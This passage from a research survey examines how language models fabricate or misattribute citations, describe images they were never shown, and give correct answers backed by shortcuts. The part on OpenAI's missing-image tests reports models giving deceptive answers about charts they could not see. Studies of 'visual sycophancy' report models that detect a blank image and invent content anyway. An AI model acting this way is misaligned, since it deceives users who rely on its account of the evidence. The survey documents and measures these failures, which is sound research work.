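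Zhao and colleagues also tested a prompt that limited references to a range of years ending in 2025. The share of Claude Sonnet's references they could confirm fell to 11.9%. The models nearly always gave dates within the range, so checking the dates alone would have revealed almost nothing wrong.

*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (Seifi and Seyfi, 2026) reports a check of 300 references from GPT-5.3, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3, which had web search switched off and were told not to fabricate anything. Two specialists in intensive care for brain injury and stroke looked up the references. They found that 85 (28.3%) did not exist and that 165 (55.0%) had some error, including the invented references and minor slips such as a wrong page number. DeepSeek-V3 invented 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%.

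The two specialists agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.91, while the physicians who rated GPT-4V's explanations reached kappas between 0.47 and 0.70. Raters can agree much more easily on whether a paper exists than on whether an argument is sound, which is the main advantage of this kind of audit.

#### Models with web search

Search reduces the problem because the model can copy a reference from a page it has found. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten commercial systems had cited. They counted an address as invented if it failed and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had no copy. An archived copy meant that the page had existed but had since gone offline.

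By this test, each system invented between 3.0% and 13.3% of its addresses. The overall rate was 10.7% for deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, and 4.8% for models with ordinary web search. However, there were only two deep research agents. Google's invented 13.3% of its addresses and OpenAI's invented 3.5%, a lower rate than most of the ordinary search models had. Google's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' addresses, so the 10.7% figure mostly reflects that one product.

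The archive is incomplete, so some of the pages counted as invented may have existed without anyone saving a copy. Still, counting every dead link as a fabrication would have roughly tripled the fabrication rate for OpenAI's agent, because about 10% of its addresses failed and roughly two-thirds of those had once worked.

Invented web addresses are also fairly easy to remove. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests each address and let them revise their citations before finishing. The share of confirmed broken addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for the other two models. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, mostly because websites blocked it, but most of those pages seemed to be live. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged.

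The models in OpenBioRQ also had search tools, and they fabricated even fewer citations. Jeong checked 4,863 citations and found no matching record for about 35 (0.7%). The first version of this check gave a number more than ten times too high because it counted temporary errors from an overloaded server as missing records.

#### Gaps in the reference database

A citation can also seem invented because the auditor's database is too small. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) tested this with 100 questions about Ukrainian law. In the models' responses, 15% to 21% of citations seemed invented when checked against a sparse database of legal citations, but only about 1% or less did when checked against a denser one. The denser database contained 1,173 of the 1,177 distinct citations.

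The ranking of the models also changed. The smaller database had penalized models for citing real law that it did not cover. The apparent rate of 15% to 21% was close to published figures for other legal AI tools, so readers could easily have taken it as confirmation of those figures.

Audits of published papers have to account for references that match no known work because of typing errors or gaps in databases, which occurred even before language models existed. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) therefore uses the earlier rate as a baseline and attributes only the excess to language models. Ansari's examples come from a narrower search by GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software. It found 100 invented references in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025, or about 1% of accepted papers. These references had got past three to five reviewers per paper. The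 1% figure reflects only fabrications that survived human checking, so it is far lower than the rates for raw model output.

### Whether the source supports the claim

Checking whether a source supports a claim requires a person or a judge model to read the source. The largest medical audit is *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Its automated system, SourceCheckup, compares each statement in a response with the sources cited for it. The audit covered seven models' responses to 800 medical questions, which produced about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Doctors independently assessed the results.

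Across the seven models, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of responses contained at least one such statement. If every response made five statements, each with an independent 30% chance of lacking support, 83% of responses would contain at least one unsupported statement. GPT-4o's actual share is much lower, so either many responses were short or the unsupported statements were concentrated in some of them.

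Models newer than GPT-4o have had similar problems. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 Stack Exchange questions to ten models with web search, including GPT-5. They downloaded the cited pages and had GPT-4o-mini grade, from 1 to 5, how well each citing sentence reflected its source. Of 761,495 citations, 30.6% scored 1 or 2, meaning that the sentence distorted the source or had no basis in it. Most citations were either fully supported or not supported at all, and few scored in the middle.

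The near match with SourceCheckup's 30% is probably a coincidence, because the rates for individual models ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku to 44.9%, and a different selection of models would have given a different average. The sample also leaves out many sources, since Seo and colleagues could download only 58% of the cited addresses, and forums were especially likely to block downloads.

Seo and colleagues also graded whether each source was of a suitable type for the subject, and found that 27.1% were not. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku ranked in opposite order on suitability and on accuracy of description. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's sources were unsuitable, but 42.3% of its citations misrepresented the source. Claude Haiku had 30.1% unsuitable sources, although it described its sources more accurately than any other model.

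*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models as deep research agents and found that their links usually worked and led to relevant pages. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the three measures for every provider, and it fell as the agents searched more.

#### OpenBioRQ's wrong papers

Jeong's audit found the widest gap between citations that exist and citations that support the claim. Over 99% of the citations led to a real record, but a judge model rated only 37.4% of those as fully supporting the claim. It rated another 46.7% as partly supporting it and 15.9% as the wrong paper, like the ophthalmology study.

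Only the last group is clearly confabulated support. A partly supporting paper might confirm one half of a sentence and not mention the other. Counting partly supporting papers would raise the rate to 62.6%, which is probably too high, because the judge read only titles and abstracts, and the full paper may contain the missing half.

The judge, GLM-5.1, was also one of the three models tested. It didn't favour its own citations, rating 56.7% of the 97 as wrong papers, compared with 13.1% for DeepSeek-V4 and 20.2% for Qwen3.6. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, put the overall rate at 10.6%. When Jeong had a sample of 149 citations judged on the full text, the rate was 16.1%, so reading only the abstract doesn't seem to have inflated the count of wrong papers. People without medical training who checked a sample flagged fewer citations than the judges did, and their agreement with the two judges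 was only low to moderate (kappas of 0.29 and 0.51). Until biomedical experts check a sample, a range of 10% to 16% is safer than either figure alone.

In OpenBioRQ, a language model wrote a reference answer to each question. Nearly all the papers cited in those answers existed, but in a sample of about 360 citations, roughly 74% did not support the claim they were cited for. Jeong therefore didn't use the citations as a key. A benchmark that scored models against those citations would have penalized them for citing the right paper.

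#### Legal research tools

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) studied commercial tools that search a legal database and write an answer with citations. They tested Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, and LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, on 202 questions. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was nearly true in the narrow sense that the links led to real documents.

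The study's grading scheme distinguishes wrong answers from correct answers with bad sources. Suppose the question is whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. An answer of yes that cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right, is correct and "grounded". The same answer with no citation is "ungrounded". The same answer citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is "misgrounded", which is confabulated support for a correct answer.

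The tools also misdescribed real cases. Asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI described a real case with a real citation number, but another judge wrote the opinion. Westlaw's tool cited a real Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, to support the opposite of what the court had decided.

The published hallucination rates combine wrong answers with misgrounded ones. They are about 17% for Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, and 33% for Westlaw's tool. The overall figures can still be used to calculate an upper limit on the share of correct answers that rest on confabulated support. Lexis+ AI gave a correct and grounded response to 65% of the questions. If all of its hallucinated responses had reached the right answer with a false source, 17 out of 82 correct answers, or 21%, would have had confabulated support. The same calculation gives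 an upper limit of 44% for Westlaw's tool, which was correct and grounded 42% of the time. The true rates are lower because some of the hallucinated responses were wrong.

Magesh and colleagues graded everything by hand, and a separate grader agreed with them on 85.4% of a sample of 48 responses. Their results are for products as they stood in spring 2024. A more recent study, *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), found that models hallucinated 66.9% of the court precedents they mentioned and 14.8% of the laws. Those figures include invented sources and real ones that the models misquoted. The gap between precedents and laws fits the pattern in Naser's audit, since a country has a limited number of statutes, which appear in many documents, while most court decisions are obscure.

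### The rate for true statements

SourceCheckup's 30% figure covers both true and false statements. Knowing or estimating what share of the statements are true would put limits on the rate among the true ones.

If 90 of 100 statements are true and 30 are unsupported, then between 22% and 33% of the true statements must be unsupported. The share is lowest if all ten false statements are unsupported, because only 20 of the 90 true statements are then unsupported. It is highest if sources support all ten false statements, since all 30 unsupported statements are then true.

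If u is the unsupported share and t is the true share, the lower limit is (u + t − 1)/t, or zero if that is negative. The upper limit is u/t, capped at 100%. The table shows these limits for an unsupported share of 30%.

| Share of statements that are true | Lowest possible rate among true statements | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 26% | 32% |
| 90% | 22% | 33% |
| 80% | 13% | 38% |
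| 70% | 0% | 43% |

The limits are useful only when most statements are true. If 70% are true, every unsupported statement could be false, so the audit would be consistent with every true statement being supported. The shares in the left-hand column are assumptions because SourceCheckup measured only whether sources supported the statements.

False statements are probably less likely than true ones to have a supporting source, which would put the real rate in the lower part of each range. But some do have one. In an example from Walters and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, cited an outdated article on PayPal's own website to confirm that Alex Chriss was the company's chief executive, five months after Enrique Lores had replaced him. An audit that checked only whether the source supported the claim would probably have passed this citation.

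### Truth and support measured together

Walters and colleagues (a different Walters from the 2023 study) tested models on 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, such as a footballer's club or a company's latest results. The models' training data had ended by then, so a model that relied on its memory would tend to give the old value, while one that used its search results properly would give the new one. The researchers knew both values, so they could grade the answer and the citation separately.

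They gave GPT-5.6 Luna and six configurations of models with downloadable weights the same saved search results. On questions that asked for a source, they compared each citation for the answer with the page it led to:

| Answer | Citations | Cited page contradicted the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Up to date | 694 | 6 (0.9%) |
| Outdated | 33 | 27 (81.8%) |

The 95% interval for the rate among correct answers is roughly 0.4% to 1.9%. The combined rate for the two groups is 33 out of 727, or 4.5%, which is five times the rate among correct answers. Someone who knew only the combined rate and the share of correct answers could have calculated that the rate among correct answers was between 0% and 4.8%. The actual rate was near the bottom of that range, as expected if bad citations mostly accompany wrong answers.

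Walters and colleagues counted a citation as bad only if the page contradicted the answer, so their result doesn't show that 99% of correct answers have good citations. A page that didn't mention the matter at all, like the ophthalmology study, would have passed. The questions also made contradiction unlikely. A model that correctly named a footballer's new club would cite a page that contradicted it only if it found the club in one place and then cited an outdated page. A medical answer with ten statements has many more chances for a mismatch.

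A judge model could approve a citation on its own, but a person had to confirm every judgment that one was bad. This protects against good citations being marked bad, but the judge model could still have approved some bad ones that nobody checked.

The study also points to a cause. Across all question types, 6.4% of graded citations were bad when the model had read only the short extracts on the search results page, compared with 2.3% when it cited a page that it had opened. With its usual web search, GPT-5.6 Luna opened no page at all in 53.6% of cases. (A model can also settle on an answer first and attach a citation afterwards, which is a matter of faithfulness.)

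An older data set, *ExpertQA* (2023), covers longer answers. Specialists supplied questions from their own professions and judged both the truth of the claims in the models' answers and the references given for them. *ExpertQA* warns that the references "can often be inadequate to support claims", even when they make the answer look trustworthy. Repeating the study with current models would probably do more to establish how often true claims lack adequate support than another large audit that checks support alone.

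### Misquotation by human authors

People also cite papers that don't support their claims. Medical researchers have studied this since the 1980s by comparing claims in published articles with the sources cited for them. In *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, Jergas and Baethge (2015) combined 28 such studies and estimated that 25.4% of quotations were wrong in some way. They classed 11.9% of quotations as major errors, which generally means the source doesn't support the claim at all.

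*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) updates their earlier review and covers 46 studies with about 32,000 quotations. Error rates were lower than in the earlier review, with 16.9% of quotations wrong and 8.0% seriously wrong. In one major error, a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder, cited sources that never mentioned the condition. A typical minor error was a reference to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

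The drop from 25.4% to 16.9% reflects a change in how the rate is calculated, not more careful authors. Many of the studies had divided the number of errors by the number of references, but articles cite each reference 1.56 times on average. If an article cites 100 references a total of 156 times and makes 25 errors, the rate is 25% per reference but 16% per quotation. The update divides by quotations throughout, estimating their number where a study hadn't reported it. When Baethge and Jergas applied the new method to the original 28 studies, the rate came to 17.0%, and they found no improvement over time. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* makes a similar correction and arrives at 14.5%.

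The closest human comparison for OpenBioRQ's wrong papers is the 8.0% rate of major errors. The models' rate of 10.6% to 15.9% is higher, but less than double. SourceCheckup's 30% is well above the human total of 16.9%, although the two use different rules. For example, many of the human studies count citing a review article instead of the original research as an error, but a check for support alone would usually accept it.

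The human articles had also been through editing and peer review, while the models' responses were first drafts. Researchers usually cite work in their own field to support an argument they have thought about, so one might expect them to cite much more accurately than they do. Like most audits of models, the human studies don't record whether the claim itself was true.

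## Experiments that withhold the image

A description of a chest X-ray is harder to check than a citation, because checking it requires someone who can read chest X-rays. Several research groups have avoided this problem by asking a model about an image without showing the model the image. They can record whether the answer is right and whether the model describes the missing image. Any such description must be invented, so nobody has to judge its accuracy.

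Researchers at Stanford University tested leading commercial models from 2025 without supplying the image. On average, the models described the missing image more than 60% of the time. The rate depends heavily on the model and the wording of the request, and it is a poor predictor of how models behave when the image is present.

### The Phantom-0 questions

The Stanford study, *MIRAGE*, introduces Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions split evenly across 20 categories, including radiology, bird identification, license plates and floor plans. A typical question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The researchers sent the questions as text with no image attached. They used GPT-5 to check whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither.

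The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas license plate as BYR 3342 and reported 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The judge looked only for an admission or a sign of doubt, so the mirage rate doesn't exactly count invented descriptions. It would include a confident one-word answer, which describes almost nothing, and exclude a response that hedged once and then described a tumour in detail.

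The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each, using a prompt that falsely stated that an image was attached. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases were more common in total. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

### Whether the prompt is to blame

One could object that the experimenters produced this result by asking a misleading question. A question about "this chest X-ray" implies that there is an X-ray, and the model may only be accepting the user's premise.

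*MIRAGE* replies that the main Phantom-0 test added no general instructions to the questions, and that real users also ask about images without such instructions. A model that relied on its input should detect that the image is missing and ask for it. Uploads do fail, and software that passes work between several models can lose an image without anyone noticing.

This is a good answer to the claim that the behaviour is harmless. A patient whose photo of a mole failed to upload needs to know that it failed, even if the question implied the photo was there. But wording does affect the mirage rate. When the researchers added the instruction "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data", most models' rates rose to between 90% and 100%. The companies' chat apps reported the missing image more often than the same models did through the programming interface, until the researchers added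 "Number of attachments: 1" to the request. Even in the main test, the researchers added "Answer based on the image" to questions that could also be read as general ones, such as what phase the moon is in.

### Correct answers without the image

Phantom-0 can't measure how often the answers are right, because there is no image to check them against. To measure this, the Stanford researchers ran four models on six existing benchmarks, three medical and three general, with and without the images or video. They divided the accuracy without images by the accuracy with them and called the result the mirage score. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 expert-level medical questions, GPT-5.1 answered 43.9% correctly without images and 65.5% with them, for a mirage score of 67%.

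Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Benchmark averages ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end. *MIRAGE* also claims that, for every model and benchmark, the accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. By the paper's own counts, this is false for Gemini 3 Pro on two benchmarks. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, that model scored 32.1% without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points.

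The mirage score also counts lucky guesses. MedXpertQA-MM has five options per question, so random guessing would score 20%. Subtracting 20 points from GPT-5.1's accuracy both with and without images lowers its mirage score from 67% to 52%. The problem is worse on the study's radiology benchmark, VQA-RAD, where the questions are yes-or-no. A model with 70% accuracy on such questions would have a mirage score of about 71% if it guessed at random whenever the image was missing.

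These benchmark results measure how much the questions reveal about their answers, not how willing a model is to invent visual details. For five of the six benchmarks, the prompt told the model that it "MUST select exactly one answer", which left little room to decline. The researchers show examples of correct answers justified by nonexistent features, but they don't count them. Phantom-0 measures only how often models respond confidently, and the benchmarks measure only how often they answer correctly, so even this experiment doesn't show what share of correct answers came with an invented description.

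Gu and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2025, using image questions from two medical journals. Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from *JAMA*. The researchers then selected 175 of the *New England Journal* questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 still got 37.7% of these right without it, compared with 20% for random guessing. GPT-4o usually refused to answer, which was the best behaviour of any model in the test but gave it the lowest score, 3.4%.

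#### Where the clues come from

The answer options seem to supply many of the clues. When Gu and colleagues shuffled the options on those 175 questions, GPT-5's accuracy without images dropped from 37.7% to 32.0%. When they replaced all four wrong options with answers from unrelated questions, accuracy dropped to 20%. This is some evidence against simple memorization, because a model that had memorized the right answer should still have recognized it among irrelevant ones. With the images present, the same replacement raised GPT-5's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%, as expected if irrelevant options are easy to rule out by looking.

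The Stanford researchers also trained a small model to exploit such clues. They trained a text-only version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On questions held back from training, it beat all the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Because it couldn't process images, it had to invent every finding in its explanations, yet some of the explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones. It had an advantage over the radiologists because it had trained on questions from the same benchmark. The result is a serious criticism of ReXVQA, but it doesn't show that the leading models answer X-ray questions in the same way.

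Telling GPT-5.1 that the image was missing made it less accurate. The Stanford researchers told the model that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and a reason. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it was lower in 23 and higher in five. The researchers suspect that a model answering as if the image exists uses patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when told to guess. That is plausible, but the comparison covers only one model, and asking for a reason also changed the prompt, which could have affected accuracy.

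Asking models to guess without the image is an unreliable way to screen a benchmark. MMMU-Pro filtered out questions that text-only models could solve, but GPT-5.1 still answered 47.9% of the remaining ones without images.

#### The B-Clean filter

*MIRAGE* proposes a stricter filter called B-Clean. It tests all the models being compared without images, removes every question that any of them answered correctly, and retests the models with images on the remaining questions. With three models, this left 240 of 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro. The ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks.

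The filter removes many questions by luck. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), even if the text contains no clues. So the removal of 77% of MicroVQA doesn't mean that 77% of its questions can be answered without images.

The remaining questions are also unusual because the text led all three models to wrong answers on them. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after filtering, which is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. A model that uses both the image and the text would do badly on such questions even if it could interpret images reasonably well. The researchers accept that filtered scores are useful only for comparing the models that were used together to filter the questions.

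### Black images and model size

Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, replaced each image with a black one of the same size. They ran nine models with downloadable weights on 1,000 questions each, and used a judge model to record whether each response contained invented content or acknowledged that there was nothing to see. The rate of invention ranged from 1.1% to 99.4% across models, while accuracy with the real images ranged only from 66.9% to 75.8%.

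They also looked at the probabilities inside each model to find out why it answered. A case counts as "visual sycophancy" if the black image makes statements such as "The image is completely black" much more probable and substantially changes the probabilities of the words in the response, but the model still invents an answer. This happened in 28.1% of the 9,000 cases. In another 47.8%, the probabilities changed in both ways, but the model refused or said that the image was blank. In the rest, the model either showed little sign of detecting the black image or gave much the same response regardless. Earlier versions of the paper put visual sycophancy at 75.9% because their test misclassified 4,299 refusals.

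The table shows some of the results, including those for a larger Llama model that Hong and Quan added to study the effect of size. Each model's name ends with its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Accuracy with the real image | Invented content for a black image | Visual sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.1% | 45.8% | 25.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 73.5% | 40.4% | 40.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.1% | 4.7% | 3.9% |
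| Qwen3-VL-32B | 75.8% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 69.9% | 45.8% | 34.3% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 71.0% | 76.4% | 48.0% |
| Molmo2-4B | 71.3% | 99.4% | 31.9% |

Visual sycophancy rose with model size in Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2, but the overall rate of invention rose only in Llama. It fell slightly in Qwen2.5-VL, where the larger model more often detected the black image and then invented an answer anyway. In Qwen3-VL, both measures fell with size. These results only partly support Hong and Quan's conclusion that larger models of the same generation fabricate more often. The two largest models ran in a compressed 4-bit form, which could have affected their behaviour.

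The change between generations is much clearer. Qwen3-VL-8B is about the same size as Qwen2.5-VL-7B and invented content about a tenth as often. Hong and Quan suspect that Alibaba changed the later stages of training, but they can't separate the effect of such a change from other differences between the generations.

### OpenAI's missing-image test

In a similar test of its own models, OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, and counted the responses it classified as deceptive. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the rate as 9% for GPT-5's reasoning model and 87% for the older o3.

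OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for this situation by removing important content from some requests, such as the image a question referred to, and rewarding the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task. The test closely resembles that training, so the improvement may not extend to other kinds of missing input.

The improvement also doesn't seem to have lasted. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later for GPT-5.2, reports a rate of about 34% for GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.2, the rate was 88.8% when the prompt required a strict output format and 54% when the format was lenient. The rise from 9% to 34% may not be real, because this card counts any attempt to answer. A response saying that the chart is missing but the value is probably 3 would count, even though it isn't deceptive.

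The rise from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 is harder to dismiss because both models took the same test. OpenAI attributes it partly to instructions such as "Only output an integer", which prevent the model from mentioning that the image is missing. That could explain why GPT-5.2's rate was 88.8% with strict instructions and 54% with lenient ones, but even the lenient rate was 20 points higher than GPT-5.1's. Between the same two models, OpenAI's estimate of all kinds of deception in real ChatGPT traffic fell from 7.7% to 1.6%, so overall deception can become less common while this failure becomes more common.

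There is no clear trend after that, because OpenAI moved to other tests. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimate deception on samples of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has no section on missing images. The deception tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover coding tasks and a broken search tool, which GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra did. Newer models may well have improved at admitting that an image is missing too, since the skills are similar, but GPT-5.2 had done slightly better than GPT-5.1 with broken tools and much worse with missing images.

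### Training models to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* that ordinary training does little to discourage mirages. A model that ignores the image incurs a training penalty equal to the information the image adds once the question is known. This is H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V), where H measures uncertainty, A is the answer, Q the question and V the image. For yes-or-no questions that the image always settles, the penalty is one bit per question if half the answers are yes, but only 0.29 bits if 95% are. The training data also contain no questions with missing or mismatched images, so they don't teach the model to decline.

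The TIDE method has two stages. In the first, the part of the model that connects images to text learns to distinguish the right image for a question from wrong ones. In the second, the model is given each training question four times: with the correct image, with a blank one, with a wrong image of the same kind (such as another patient's X-ray), and with an unrelated image. It learns to answer when the image is correct and to decline otherwise.

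Ten models were trained with TIDE, some more than once with different random seeds, and tested on 1,000 new questions. When the image was blank or wrong, the models answered as if they had valid evidence in 45% to 88% of cases before training and 3% to 18% after. Blank images no longer caused any of these mirages, and most of those that remained involved a wrong image of the same kind as the right one. On MMStar, a benchmark not used in the training, the mirage rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, and accuracy stayed within one point of the original.

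The drawback is that the models sometimes decline to answer when the image is fine. Across four training runs of one model with the same settings, this happened with between 3.5% and 25% of valid images. The theory also does not fully explain the result. Ahmed and colleagues prove that a particular training loss rules out models that ignore the image, but training a model with that exact loss barely changed its mirage rate. The gains seem to come from the examples with blank and wrong images, and general training in refusal did not produce them.

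### When the image is present

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with images and 60 without. The text alone was enough for those 60 answers, but the model may still have read the images correctly when it had them. Some of the 20 extra correct answers could also come with partly invented descriptions. The accuracy without images therefore sets neither a minimum nor a maximum on the flawed-support rate with images. Measuring that rate requires comparing the descriptions with the images, as the physicians who reviewed GPT-4V did.

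Tests with the wrong image are closer to normal use than tests with a blank one, because the image at least has content. Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and swapped each image for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, so its answers often failed to follow the new image, though some of the new images may have been harder to read. Hong and Quan paired questions with unrelated photographs and found that the nine models described things that weren't in the photograph in 9.7% to 54.2% of cases. Qwen3-VL-32B, which almost never invented content for a black image, did so for 14.3% of the unrelated photographs. Together with the errors that remained after TIDE, this suggests that detecting a blank image is easier than the rest of the problem.

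In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried to detect mirages from a model's internal activity while it had the image. They point out that the response alone can't show whether the model used the image, so they labeled responses by comparing them with the model's responses to the same questions without the image. They called a response mirage-like if the model still gave the same answer in similar words, and not mirage-like if it now said it couldn't answer. They then looked for questions where a slight rewording moved the response from one group to the other, and trained simple classifiers on the activity behind each response.

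When comparing two matched responses, the best classifiers were right 92% of the time for the model Ovis2.5-2B and 77% for the model Qwen3-VL-32B. A user normally has only one response. On single responses, a standard linear classifier using the same activity was right 72% and 61% of the time, respectively, where guessing would give 50%.

The labels are also uncertain. A model can read an X-ray correctly and give the same answer, in much the same words, that it would have guessed without the image. This method would label that response mirage-like. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages have two causes. On some questions a model answers straight from the text, and on others the same model may form something like a false image internally. If so, removing textual clues from benchmarks would help only with the first cause. They leave a causal test of this two-cause explanation to future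 work.

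## Model-graded studies of reasoning at large scale

To check a mathematical solution, someone has to follow it step by step, and there are too few experts to do that for thousands of solutions. The largest studies therefore use judge models. On IneqMath, a benchmark of olympiad-level inequality problems, having judge models mark one model's solutions to the whole test costs about $25.

These studies flag from 8% to more than 90% of a model's correct answers. They mostly flag inadequate support, such as a guess or a missing step, and the highest rates come from the strictest rules.

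### How a judge model grades a solution

A judge model receives the problem, the solution and instructions, and returns its verdict in a fixed format. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical procedure. Software divides the solution into numbered steps. The judge then lists the defects it finds, each with a step number, an explanation, a quotation as evidence and a severity rating from neutral to fatal.

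In one example, a solution to an olympiad problem included the false claim that every root of a certain equation, apart from 1, had an absolute value below 1. The judge's counterexample was the simplest case, r² + r − 2 = 0, which has the roots 1 and −2. The judge rated the defect fatal because the rest of the argument depended on the claim. A person can check the counterexample in a minute without reading the whole solution.

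Current models can write solutions with hundreds of steps, and a single judge tends to miss defects in them. Wang and colleagues (a different Wang from the study of repeated attempts) therefore have several judges list defects separately. Another model then merges the lists, or the judges debate them until they agree or run out of new arguments.

Giving each judge a narrower task can also help. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, introduced IneqMath and first tried a single judge that looked for every kind of flaw. It agreed poorly with human markers on 80 solutions, so they replaced it with four judges, each looking for one flaw: a general claim based on a few numerical examples, a gap in the logic, a rounded value where the argument needs an exact one, or an arithmetic mistake. The arithmetic judge converts the calculations into Python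 code and runs it. A fifth judge checks the final answer, and a solution counts as sound only if it passes all five.

Ren and colleagues, who study solution hacks, have their judges assess the method as a whole. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro vote on whether a solution is a hack, without seeing the reference answer. When one of these models produced the solution, it does not vote, and the other two must agree. The team refined the judges' instructions using solutions labelled by PhD-level specialists, but the panel still misses many of the hacks they identified.

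### What counts as a shortcut

Ren and colleagues use three tests to separate solution hacks, the correct answers in which a shortcut replaces an essential step, from unusual but legitimate methods:

- The shortcut replaces a step that the problem is meant to test. Guessing a minor intermediate value doesn't count.
- The shortcut bypasses the tested skill. A method can differ from the reference solution and still use that skill.
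- The reasoning doesn't establish the answer. For example, it may show only that a guess fits some of the conditions.

In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed that the sulfate is 81% thallium, but did not calculate the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), which would have ruled both out. The answer has inadequate support because the response, though entirely true, does not exclude the alternatives.

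A solution to a similar problem also tried a candidate, iron, but passed the audit. The model had first derived from the data an equation that any candidate had to satisfy, and it used this to exclude the other metals.

The tests can conflict. The model that found six consecutive primes by search bypassed the tested skill, but its final check did establish the answer. Ren and colleagues still say that the case meets all three criteria, because the model checked only whether the primes matched the given product. Their guidelines allow a conclusive check of candidates only where testing candidates is an accepted method for the problem.

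The definition also makes sense only for questions that test a derivation. An early version of the audit flagged 75.5% of the responses to questions that test knowledge, because recalling the answer was the expected method for those questions.

### Shortcuts and gaps behind correct answers

The main part of the study covers 3,528 solutions by eleven models. The mathematics, physics and chemistry problems come from competitions and Humanity's Last Exam. The share of correct answers that the panel flagged ranged from 8.2% to 44.1%.

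| Model | Answer accuracy | Flagged, all solutions | Flagged, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 14.1% | 8.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.7% | 17.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 20.5% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 20.9% | 21.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 38.2% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 50.3% | 28.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 22.7% | 23.9% |
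| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 60.4% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 35.7% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 22.0% | 21.0% |

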